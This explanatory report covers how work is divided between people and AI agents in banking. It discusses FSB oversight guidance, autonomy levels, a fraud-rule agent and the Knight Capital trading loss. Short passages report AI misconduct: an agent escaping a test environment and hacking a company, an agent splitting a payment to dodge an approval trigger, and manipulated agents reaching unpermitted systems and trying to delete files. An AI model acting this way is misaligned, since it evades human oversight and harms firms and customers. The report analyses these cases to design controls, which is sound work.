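Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, focus their method on the chance that a failure gets past the controls. They calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure then causes harm at the chosen level of automation, and the severity of the harm. In their stylised credit example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures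 get through and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review of approvals above $10,000, 15% get through and the lender loses $225,000 a month. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off with it.

By the same arithmetic, review is still worth its cost if the reviewers perform much worse and raise the share of failures stopped only from 15% to 22%. But there are more losses to prevent in the example than at the bakery's bank, and the example leaves out the cost of good loans that reviewers refuse. It also assumes that the system's failure rate stays the same however much the lender automates. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that high automation might discourage testing, and they leave the empirical work to others.

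### What each party must see, predict and direct

An expected-cost calculation can show that a pair would do better than either member without showing how to make the pair work. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed a method for that problem, coactive design, largely through work on robots that people operate from a distance. Its main tool is interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the job into subtasks and asks, for each one, whether a party can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. She then asks how the other party could help. Wherever one depends on the other or could benefit from its help, the design has to supply three things:

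- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other's work and situation.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

Designers of aviation assistants use the same three properties. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) argues that they should consider the demands of coordination as early as possible in the design. For the credit assistant, the approver's side of the analysis might look like this:

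| Subtask | She must see | She must predict | She must direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures | The page behind each figure | Which documents the software misreads | Corrections, with every ratio recalculated |
| Drafting the narrative | The evidence for each claim | Whether a second run would differ | Further checks, such as on the largest customer |
| Flagging risks | Which checks the software ran and which it skipped | Which kinds of fraud it tends to miss | The threshold for raising a flag |

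The software also depends on people. It needs to receive the approver's corrections, or it will repeat a mistake in the next paragraph. It needs notice of changes to the bank's lending policy. If the bakery's lease agreement is missing, it must be able to request it and hold the proposal until somebody replies.

Fitts's list would assign extraction to the software without specifying anything further. Interdependence analysis also assigns extraction to the software, but adds a link from every figure to its source. That link may matter more to the bakery's application than whether a person or software copies the numbers.

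A bank in Hong Kong has built part of such a design. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes a model that assesses whether a small business is eligible for a loan and sets out its reasoning in steps, so that loan officers can check the logic quickly and escalate cases where the reasoning is flawed. In the Authority's illustration, the model compares average revenue of HK$15 million with a minimum of HK$10 million, and a debt coverage ratio of 1.4 with a threshold of 1.2. An officer can check both figures against the accounts. In the next step, the model reports no red flags in the transaction history, which the officer can confirm only by reading that history. The written explanation may also omit something that influenced the model's answer.

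Visible reasoning therefore helps most with the errors that are already easiest to check. A better display for the red-flag step would list the software's searches and the accounts they covered, so that an officer could spot a missing account.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines how each of the same handovers could fail. The analyst draws the human's and the machine's activities side by side and marks every point where information passes between them. For each point, the analyst asks whether the same input always produces the same output, whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output, and whether performance declines gradually near the limits of what the system was built for. The analyst then traces each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

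In the invented air traffic example, a controller who cannot understand a recommended landing order in time may start to ignore the system or follow it blindly. An approver could do either too. If a minor correction moves the bakery's coverage ratio from 1.19 to 1.21 and the narrative changes from negative to positive, she may stop believing either version. Showing her how close the ratio is to the threshold would take very little effort and would prevent some of that.

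### Responsibility without authority

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, who study how people work with aircraft automation, set out five requirements for function allocation in a 2014 review. Each party must be able to perform each of its functions individually and all of them together. The allocation must also produce reasonable teamwork, suit the way the work changes over time, and come from deliberate design.

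The credit assistant could run into trouble when all the functions have to be performed together. It can produce a proposal every 15 minutes, or 32 in an eight-hour day, but an approver who needs 45 minutes to check a proposal properly can manage only about ten. If the bank expects her to clear all 32, she has to check them less thoroughly, and the miss rate in the expected-cost formula goes up. The formula treats that rate as fixed for each person, though it depends partly on her workload.

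Pritchett, Feigh and their colleagues also looked for cases where one party has the authority to carry out a function while another remains responsible for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, which is work that a list of who does what leaves out. The approver who signs the bakery's loan is responsible for it, but the assistant has in practice chosen which facts she considers. Her authority to refuse the loan is little use if she never learns about the lease.

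*From Tool to Agent* (2026) found similar arrangements in interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, some of whom remained responsible for outcomes after authority had shifted to an AI system. Sixteen interviews can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) gives a practical test for this problem. An organisation that expects someone to review an AI system's output must provide time, criteria, access to evidence, training, and the authority to reject or correct it. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless".

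The FSB adds incentive to ability and authority. Incentive is probably the easiest of the three to get wrong, because an ordinary productivity target can undo a careful review procedure. If the bank judges the approver by how many proposals she clears, every hour she spends looking for a missing lease counts against her. The FSB suggests that firms reward the quality of oversight decisions and investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Such a pattern could mean that the reviewer has stopped checking or that the recommendations are good, so the bank has to examine some of the cases to find out which.

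Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, a position paper mainly about education, point out that being able to detect an error does not give someone permission to override the system, and that formal authority does not make anyone competent. For example, a junior analyst may know that the bakery's figures are wrong but have no power to stop the proposal, while a senior approver who could stop it may not have read a set of accounts closely for two years.

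A bank can fix the mismatch by giving the approver the evidence and time she needs, or by moving some of the responsibility to others. For example, the team that runs the extraction software could be responsible for wrong figures, and the approver for her judgement of the figures she received. The bank would then have to record exactly what she saw, or each could blame the other when the bakery defaults.

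The question gets harder if the assistant passes work to other AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that delegation in such chains should cover the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, and should set clear roles and boundaries. Under this proposal, a bank would at least have to record who is accountable for the extracted lease before an agent starts searching for it.

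### A 2026 method that lets the allocation change

All four methods are older than today's AI systems, and a bank that uses them has to decide when to repeat the exercise. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) makes repetition part of the method. The Human–AI Integration Framework rates each task on how well defined it is, how easy the output is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has performed on that type of task. A table converts the ratings into one of four tiers. In Tier 1, the AI assists a person who does the work. In Tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. In Tier 3, a person reviews a sample. In Tier 4, the AI works within set limits and people handle the exceptions. The framework rules out AI altogether for some tasks.

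Extraction is well defined and easy to verify, but errors in it can lead to a bad loan. Even with a good record, the assistant would get Tier 2, so a person would check every proposal's figures. The narrative is less well defined and harder to verify, so it falls in Tier 1, where the analyst writes and the AI helps. Nobody can verify the lending decision until the loan matures, and an error is serious, so the framework keeps AI out of it. Under these ratings, which involve some judgement, the bank in the FSB's case study already gives AI too large a role by letting software draft the narrative.

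Tier assignments then change as evidence accumulates. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before promotion from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4, with error rates below a set limit and no critical errors. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger. Making demotion faster than promotion suits systems that change with updates, because a wrong promotion does more damage than a needless demotion.

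This method suits lending less well. Bara's illustrative team works in two-week cycles, so three cycles take six weeks, and hardly any loan goes bad that quickly. A bank could promote the assistant before discovering any of its mistakes, and would be slow to demote it for the same reason. The bank would have to base promotion on old loans with known outcomes, or on errors that people can find at once, such as wrong figures.

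Bara has not tested the framework in the field, describes its thresholds as estimates, and allows for only one AI system per task. The table also has no entry for a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI's record is still "emerging", a label that may fit software that gets up to a fifth of its figures wrong. The framework requires a named person to accept accountability for every output, even in tiers where that person reviews only some of them. This makes it clear whom to ask after a loss, but if that person lacks the authority and evidence that Feigh and Pritchett's work calls for, the requirement could create the mismatch they warned about.

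### Where the methods disagree

| Method | Extracting figures | Drafting the narrative | Deciding on the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitts's list | Software | Person in 1951, unclear now | Person |
| Expected cost, invented figures | Needs its own error rates | Needs its own error rates | Both, if the person catches at least 60% of the software's misses; otherwise software |
| Interdependence analysis | Software, with links to sources | Software, with evidence and corrections | Person who can order further checks |
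| Feigh and Pritchett | Software, if someone with authority answers for errors | Same condition | Person, if she has enough time and real authority |
| Bara | Software, with full review | Person, with AI help | Person, without AI |

The methods give largely similar results for extraction and differ most on the decision, partly because they consider different factors. Expected cost includes only what the bank can price, and Bara's framework excludes AI from a serious decision that nobody can verify, even if the AI makes it better than people do. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Roth and colleagues, which concluded that allocating functions fundamentally means exploring trade-offs between alternatives. On that view, a bank should not expect one method to determine the allocation.

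The four methods are useful at different points. Fitts's list is quick to apply but adds little once the bank has measured its own error rates. Expected cost is the best method for deciding whether a human review is worth paying for, provided someone justifies the prices it uses. Interdependence analysis is the most useful for designing the approver's screen. The check for responsibility without authority works best as a veto. If the approver cannot see the evidence or cannot refuse the loan, the bank should not count her as a safeguard, regardless of the other methods' results.

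Much of the disagreement over the lending decision depends on how many of the software's misses the approver catches, which a bank can measure. It could take old loans that went bad but that the assistant still describes favourably, disguise them, mix them with current proposals and count how many the approver refuses. Bara suggests a similar test with planted errors. With 40 such loans, the estimate could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, but that is precise enough to tell a catch rate of 75% from one of 40%. At 40%, on the invented figures, her review costs the bank about £78 more per application than it saves. Before dropping the review, the bank should repeat the test with fewer proposals a day and a link to the source of every figure, since she may have missed the bad loans because of the workload and screen the bank gave her.

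## Five roles for AI agents and their use by financial regulators

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy specifically for AI agents, based on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The person who signs the bakery's loan is an approver. This scale describes what the person can still do, so it is closer to what a bank needs when writing a job description than the older ten-level scale, which mostly describes what the machine does.

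The "user" in this scale is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A bank could therefore say that its payment agent has an approver even if that approver is also software. Anyone who relies on the scale as evidence of human oversight has to check whether a person fills the role.

### What each role leaves to the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with one hypothetical agent that helps produce a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model, tools and environment are the same in every role.

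In the operator role, the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms when she opens a search engine and code when she opens a code editor, but it acts on a suggestion only after she accepts it. She keeps control of the whole job, which suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences. The weakness of this role is that the agent may not recognise when its help includes a decision that belongs to the user, such as judging which sources are most reliable in order to list them first.

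A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. She edits its plan, assigns it the reading and does the data analysis herself. She can take over its part at any time, for example if it starts repeating steps or inventing references. Handovers are the main difficulty, because the agent may be in the middle of a long task when she wants to take it over. She also has to learn what the agent does badly before she can delegate well.

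When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for her preferences and knowledge. She can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but she may be unable to edit its output or take over. If she dislikes a step in the plan, she tells the agent, which writes a new one. Asking the right questions early matters a good deal, because one late correction can force many others.

The agent contacts an approver only when it can't continue without her, for example because it has failed at something, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential action. She can list in advance the actions that require her approval. The agent chooses a format for the report and asks her to confirm it, whereas it would ask a user in the consultant role which format she wanted. It also makes many choices without telling her, such as skipping articles it can't open. Feng and colleagues recommend this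 role for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They warn that a bored approver may consent without reading, that the agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential, and that an agent whose aims conflict with hers could gradually lead her to approve riskier actions.

An observer can read the agent's activity log and stop everything with an emergency switch, but cannot correct individual steps, so small errors can compound and ruin the whole result. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where the material is so complex that a person would add mistakes, or where the agent works in a closed simulation.

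One common arrangement fits none of the five roles. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, software releases a payment after ten minutes unless the investigator objects. She is not an approver, because the payment can go through without her consent. She has more control than an observer as defined in the five roles, because she can stop one payment without shutting down the whole system. A bank that uses such a veto should describe how it works, since calling the investigator an approver or an observer would mislead.

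### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. This makes autonomy distinct from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

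When a supplier releases a better model, a bank can install it and keep the approver, without giving the agent more freedom.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when the agent itself decides when to ask. An agent told to seek approval for consequential payments must be capable of recognising them. If it fails to recognise one, it acts as though the human were only an observer, whatever its designers intended. The bank can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by putting the check outside the agent, for example in a payment system that refuses any transfer above £5,000 without a code from a member of staff. Autonomy is then fully a design choice, because the limit holds even when the agent misjudges a payment.

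Measuring autonomy raises a similar problem. Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of tasks and finding the least human help it needs to reach a chosen pass rate. If the pass rate is 90%, an agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 92% with approvals would count as an approver-level agent. But it might need the approvals because its designers made it wait for consent as a safeguard, or because it gets stuck at login pages, a weakness the next version may not have. An evaluator could distinguish these cases using records of what the person did during the test, but not from the level alone.

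### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, which might be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

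That information would matter most where several agents work together. No work starts if every agent waits for an operator, and agents that are all designed for only an observer may communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit them. A certificate could also guide testing. Testers would look closely at when and how an agent asks for advice if it works with a consultant, while the quality of its planning matters more if it has an observer.

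A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A change to any of them could invalidate it, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal for minor updates. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the models underneath their products without adequate notice, so a bank that rents its model could keep relying on a certificate that no longer applied.

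The larger limitation is that the certificate covers the agent's behaviour but not the approver's. An agent could pass every test by stopping to ask for approval, and then work for someone who clicks "yes" within two seconds. Feng and colleagues make a related point about AI companies' safety frameworks, which treat an agent as riskier if it can earn money entirely on its own. They argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do the same carries similar risks.

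### How the Mills Review uses the scale

The scale reached British regulation in July 2026, when Mills used it to describe how retail finance might change by 2030. He gives an example for each role and explains how the risks change from one to the next:

| Human role | Example in retail finance | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator role | AI summarises a product's terms | Inaccuracy, poor evidence, misplaced reliance |
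| Collaborator | AI compares savings products with the user's input | Influence that resembles advice, over-reliance, weak challenge |
| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | The same as for a collaborator |
| Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | Permissions and safeguards set badly in advance |
| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review | Unclear consent, accountability, audit trail and redress |

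Suppose a customer has £20,000 in an account that pays almost no interest. If an AI tool misstates the terms of a better account, she can check them before she moves the money. But an agent with a standing instruction to find the best rate might move the money for her into an account that locks it away for two years, and she might only find out when she needs it to repair a leaking roof. She agreed to the instruction but not to locking the money away, and it is unclear whether she consented to the transfer in any sense that should count against her.

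Mills found that one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them, and that about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few of them realise that formal routes to compensation won't apply.

Mills's review defines the roles somewhat differently from Feng and colleagues, so two firms could both cite the scale and mean different divisions of work. In Feng and colleagues' version, the consultant advises an agent that leads. Mills keeps that meaning in his example of the switching plan, but in his executive summary the AI recommends and the human decides, which gives the person considerably more power. His observer also has more control than theirs, because she sets the limits within which the system acts and can change the conditions for the next transfer.

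Mills applies the same five terms to customers and to a firm's staff. When a customer approves a transfer that her bank's agent has prepared, she is the approver, while the bank's employees may only be observers of thousands of such transfers. A firm that tells a regulator "a human approves every transfer" therefore hasn't said what its own staff check.

Mills does not expect every use of AI to move through all five roles, and he thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit the current rules or the British public. Firms will have to decide whether a person approves an action beforehand, supervises during the work or reviews only the exceptions. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to find risks across firms that no single firm can see. He describes these tools as supporting and enhancing human supervision, which would keep the regulator's own AI short of the observer role.

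### The limits of watching an agent

International guidance uses different terms. In its draft of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board listed six common forms of human oversight. They overlap with the five roles only in part:

| Form of oversight | What people do | Nearest of the five roles |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approver, but for every decision |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI monitor | Observer with software to help |
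| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Between approver and observer |
| Human-in-command | Set the agent's limits and degree of autonomy | None |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or hand its work back to people in steps | Observer |
| Contestability | Appeal against a result | None |

The last row covers someone the five-role scale omits. A customer refused a loan may never have used the agent, but she has the strongest reason to challenge it and may know facts that the bank's staff do not. The scale omits human-in-command for a different reason, since the person who sets the limits may never deal with the agent.

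The draft calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as their use grows, because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them. If an agent handles 100 cases a day and takes 300 steps in each, a person who needs ten seconds to check a step would need 83 hours to check one day's work. The bank would have to employ about 12 people to watch a single agent. Skipping the checks would be unsafe even if each step were very reliable. If every step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, about 26% of the cases will still contain at least one error.

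The draft suggests that another AI system may have to help with the monitoring. That leaves people with less to read, but the second system can miss the same problems as the first, particularly if both use the same underlying model. The draft also says that the institution and the individuals in it remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

The draft's more practical suggestions concern what people should decide before an agent starts work. A bank can prohibit some actions and require approval for others, such as steps outside the agent's original task. It can require two people to authorise large transactions, or keep the agent out of the payment system so that a person must make the transfer. It can also log which databases the agent opens, since a lending agent that starts reading unrelated customers' records has probably strayed from its task. The draft also advises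 having staff who did not design the system monitor it, because designers may trust their own work too readily.

These measures take far less of people's time than watching every step, but they work only if someone foresaw the kind of action that causes trouble.

### What changed in October

The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the text calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB attributed the stronger wording to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks of agents. Policymakers had also become more worried after a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and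 hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A trigger turns a general duty to supervise into a condition that software can check. For example, a bank might require approval for any payment above £5,000 to a new account. If 400 of its 10,000 daily payments meet that condition and each takes three minutes to examine, the reviews take 20 hours a day, which is work for about three people. Lowering the limit to £1,000 without adding staff would make each review weaker. If 2,000 payments then qualified, the same three people would have about 38 seconds for each.

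Agents can also get round a trigger without anyone intending it. Suppose the bank tells an agent to clear the payment queue by five o'clock, and approvals take an hour. The agent could meet its deadline by splitting an £8,000 payment into two of £4,000. A sensible trigger would add up all payments sent to the same account over several days.

That risk helps to explain the most striking deletion from the draft, which had advised firms with growing numbers of agents to adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reports.

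Comparing an agent to an employee has some merit, because an agent also needs something like an identity, limited access to systems and a manager. But a manager also relies on unwritten assumptions about employees. Most clerks would understand that splitting a payment to avoid a check defeats the purpose of the check. A clerk's good record is also reasonable evidence of how they will behave next month, while an agent's behaviour can change overnight with a new version of its model.

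The final text drops the comparison but keeps the useful controls. 葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, reports that it recommends a unique identifier for every agent, so that firms can tell its actions from a person's. The text also introduces "least agency", under which an agent gets only the permissions and access its task requires.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that in an insurer's tests, the testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An approval trigger inside the agent might not have helped, because a manipulated agent may not ask for approval. But an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whoever instructs it.

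### Should the guidance become rules?

The final text contains 12 voluntary practices, which the FSB says firms can adapt to their size and risks. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the FSB's leadership. A firm could still worry that national regulators will turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules.

The worry has some basis. The FSB's members include 71 regulators and central banks in 25 jurisdictions, and the law firm Skadden expects the document to shape what those regulators demand, 葉 reports. A bank examiner who has read that one large bank approves every fraud rule by hand may ask other banks why they don't. A uniform rule could also do harm. If every bank had to get approval for payments above £1,000, a bank with few staff would end up with the 38-second checks.

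Letting firms decide freely when an AI agent's action needs human approval also has a problem. The firm that sets the threshold also pays for the reviewers, so it may set the threshold to save money, and many UK firms with AI policies don't report monitoring their systems. A regulator could let each firm set its own threshold but require it to show how many bad actions its reviewers catch at that threshold. This would give the firm a reason to find out whether its approvals work.

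### An agent that writes fraud rules

The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large international bank that uses an agent to keep up with new kinds of fraud. The bank's data science and engineering teams built the agent in three months, on top of AI systems that already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. The agent runs continuously. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses its severity, analyses the context and proposes a detection rule. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

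The agent has contributed to writing or updating three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The draft says that it helped to reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025. That is impressive if the agent caused most of the reduction, but comparing two years can't establish that, because the bank may have improved other controls or criminals may have moved to easier targets. "Contributed to" could mean anything from creating a rule to adjusting one number in it. The results don't include how many honest payments the new rules stopped, so part of the reduction may have come from rules that also inconvenienced customers.

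Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. According to 葉, the agent leads 75% of the bank's card fraud rules and monitors the 80 million signals itself. In the draft, the older systems do this monitoring.

On the five-role scale the analysts are approvers. That is accurate for the writing of a rule, but the rule then applies to payments that no analyst examines first. Dividing both decisions into four stages shows the difference:

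| Stage | Deciding on a new rule | Applying it to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Monitoring systems and the agent collect signals | Software reads the payment's details |
| Analysing | The agent assesses the pattern and its context | Software compares the payment with the rule |
| Choosing | The agent proposes a rule, and analysts approve or refuse it | The rule determines the response |
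| Acting | The bank puts the rule into effect | Software warns the customer or stops the payment |

The case study concentrates on how the bank makes detection rules, so the right-hand column is an inference from how such rules normally work. If it is correct, people act as approvers of the rule and at most as observers of each payment. If an analyst spends half an hour on a rule that affects 2,000 payments a day, the first day's payments get an average of less than a second of human attention each, and that average falls with each further day the rule runs.

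This trade-off may be reasonable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that the bank chose the most hands-on of the six forms of oversight, even though the same draft suggests that people may not be able to monitor agents in real time. But a bank has far fewer rules than payments, so its analysts can keep approving rules long after they would have given up approving payments.

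Analysts can also test a rule before they decide. Suppose a proposed rule would have matched 60,000 of last month's payments, of which 1,200 were fraudulent. That is 2%, or 49 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Under the costs assumed earlier for the £8,000 payment, holding is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above about 2.4%. An analyst could therefore reasonably let the rule send a warning for payments of that kind but not hold them. Someone reviewing one payment at a time could not make that judgement as well.

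Another advantage over an agent that stops payments on its own judgement is that anyone in the fraud team can read the rules this agent proposes, even though its learned model is unreadable. If the bank records who approved each rule and when, an investigator can later connect a sudden rise in blocked cards with a particular decision. According to the case study, analysts approve all new rules, but it is unclear whether they also approve the agent's changes to existing rules, which can affect as many customers as a new rule even when the changes are small.

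The approver label also obscures the agent's failures to propose rules. If the agent overlooks a new kind of fraud, the analysts have no rule to reject, and the failure appears only in later losses. A rule that blocks honest customers, by contrast, would probably produce complaints within hours. The case study reports no failures, so it cannot show how one would be discovered. To find missing rules, analysts would have to review confirmed frauds that no rule caught and ask why the agent had not proposed one.

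Responsibility is simpler here than with a purchased system because the bank built the agent it uses and cannot blame an outside provider for the design. In Britain, an executive would also be accountable under the rules for senior managers. An analyst who approved a bad rule might still share the blame inside the bank, but that would be fair only if she had the time and test results to judge the rule.

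Whether the analysts act as a real check depends partly on how often they refuse proposals. The case study doesn't give their refusal rate, and the rate would be hard to interpret alone. If analysts never refuse a good proposal, the refusal rate is the share of proposals that are bad multiplied by the share of those that analysts catch. A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of proposals are bad and analysts catch them all, or that 30% are bad and analysts catch one in ten.

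Reviewing the approved rules a second time would distinguish these cases. None of the approved rules is bad in the first case, but in the second 27 of every 97 are, so an independent team that examined 20 would expect to find five or six bad ones. The review would take perhaps a few days and would reveal much more about the bank's oversight than the word "approver" does.

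## Knight Capital's trading loss of August 2012

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time. The program followed fixed instructions that engineers could read and contained no AI, which makes the case a useful comparison for systems whose behaviour is learned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

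The program, called SMARS, was a router. It took a customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until the customer had all the shares. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders of 100. Without a count of the shares bought so far, the router won't stop after the tenth.

Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, once had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter earlier in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but nobody noticed for seven years because no order used it.

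In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

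Knight staff received 97 automatic emails warning of a problem before the market opened at 9:30. Pre-market orders caused an internal system to send the emails from about 8:01 a.m., and they referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 parent orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 per order. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

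### What the people could still do

Dividing the morning's work into the four stages shows how little of it Knight had kept for people:

| Stage | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Received orders and reports of completed trades | Saw positions on a screen after the trades |
| Analysing | One part recognised that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information | Had to work out where the positions came from |
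| Choosing | SMARS decided whether to send another child order | Had no part in individual orders |
| Acting | SMARS sent the order | Could disconnect the system, but had no guidance on when to do so |

On the five-role scale, Knight's staff were observers. The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for anyone to assess. But disconnecting the router would have taken only one decision, and 45 minutes was ample time to make it. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened.

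Much of the delay was due to the monitoring tool. It raised no alarms and did not display each account's limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The unwanted shares collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell what was causing the build-up. Even alert professionals would have struggled with this tool, regardless of what experiments on human monitoring eventually show about complacency.

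A better screen would have shortened the incident, but human monitoring still wouldn't have been enough. Assuming a steady pace, Knight's positions grew by about $148 million a minute. If an observer had understood the problem and disconnected the router within one minute, Knight would still have had to unwind that much, at a cost of perhaps $10 million.

### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, a natural step because an update often causes the failures that closely follow it. The new code was the only thing preventing those servers from running Power Peg. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, and Power Peg now responded to them on all eight servers. If the servers shared the orders equally, the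 proportion of flagged orders that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them.

Undoing an update is safe only if everything that depends on it is undone too. Knight restored the old program but kept using the flag with its new meaning. A bank could make a similar mistake if it returns to an earlier version of an AI model but keeps instructions or approval thresholds that its staff wrote for the newer one.

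Knight could have disconnected the router before looking for the cause. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, and a technician might reasonably hesitate to do that without permission. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### What the market access rule required

The SEC's market access rule already covered this kind of accident. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders of an abnormal price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year,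 and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule calls for rejecting orders before they reach the market, so a screen that displays completed trades cannot satisfy it. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, but those checks could not catch errors that arose within SMARS. The SEC found no adequate control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would automatically block further orders.

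Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm's controls met the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders. The chief executive's March 2012 certificate was also defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

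Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their routers. The order penalised only the firm, not the technician or the chief executive.

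### Limits and stop controls today

The US market access rule remains in force. In June 2026 the SEC proposed a large rollback of other stock market rules, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes its proposed changes to this one as conforming amendments, which would update references to the rules being removed.

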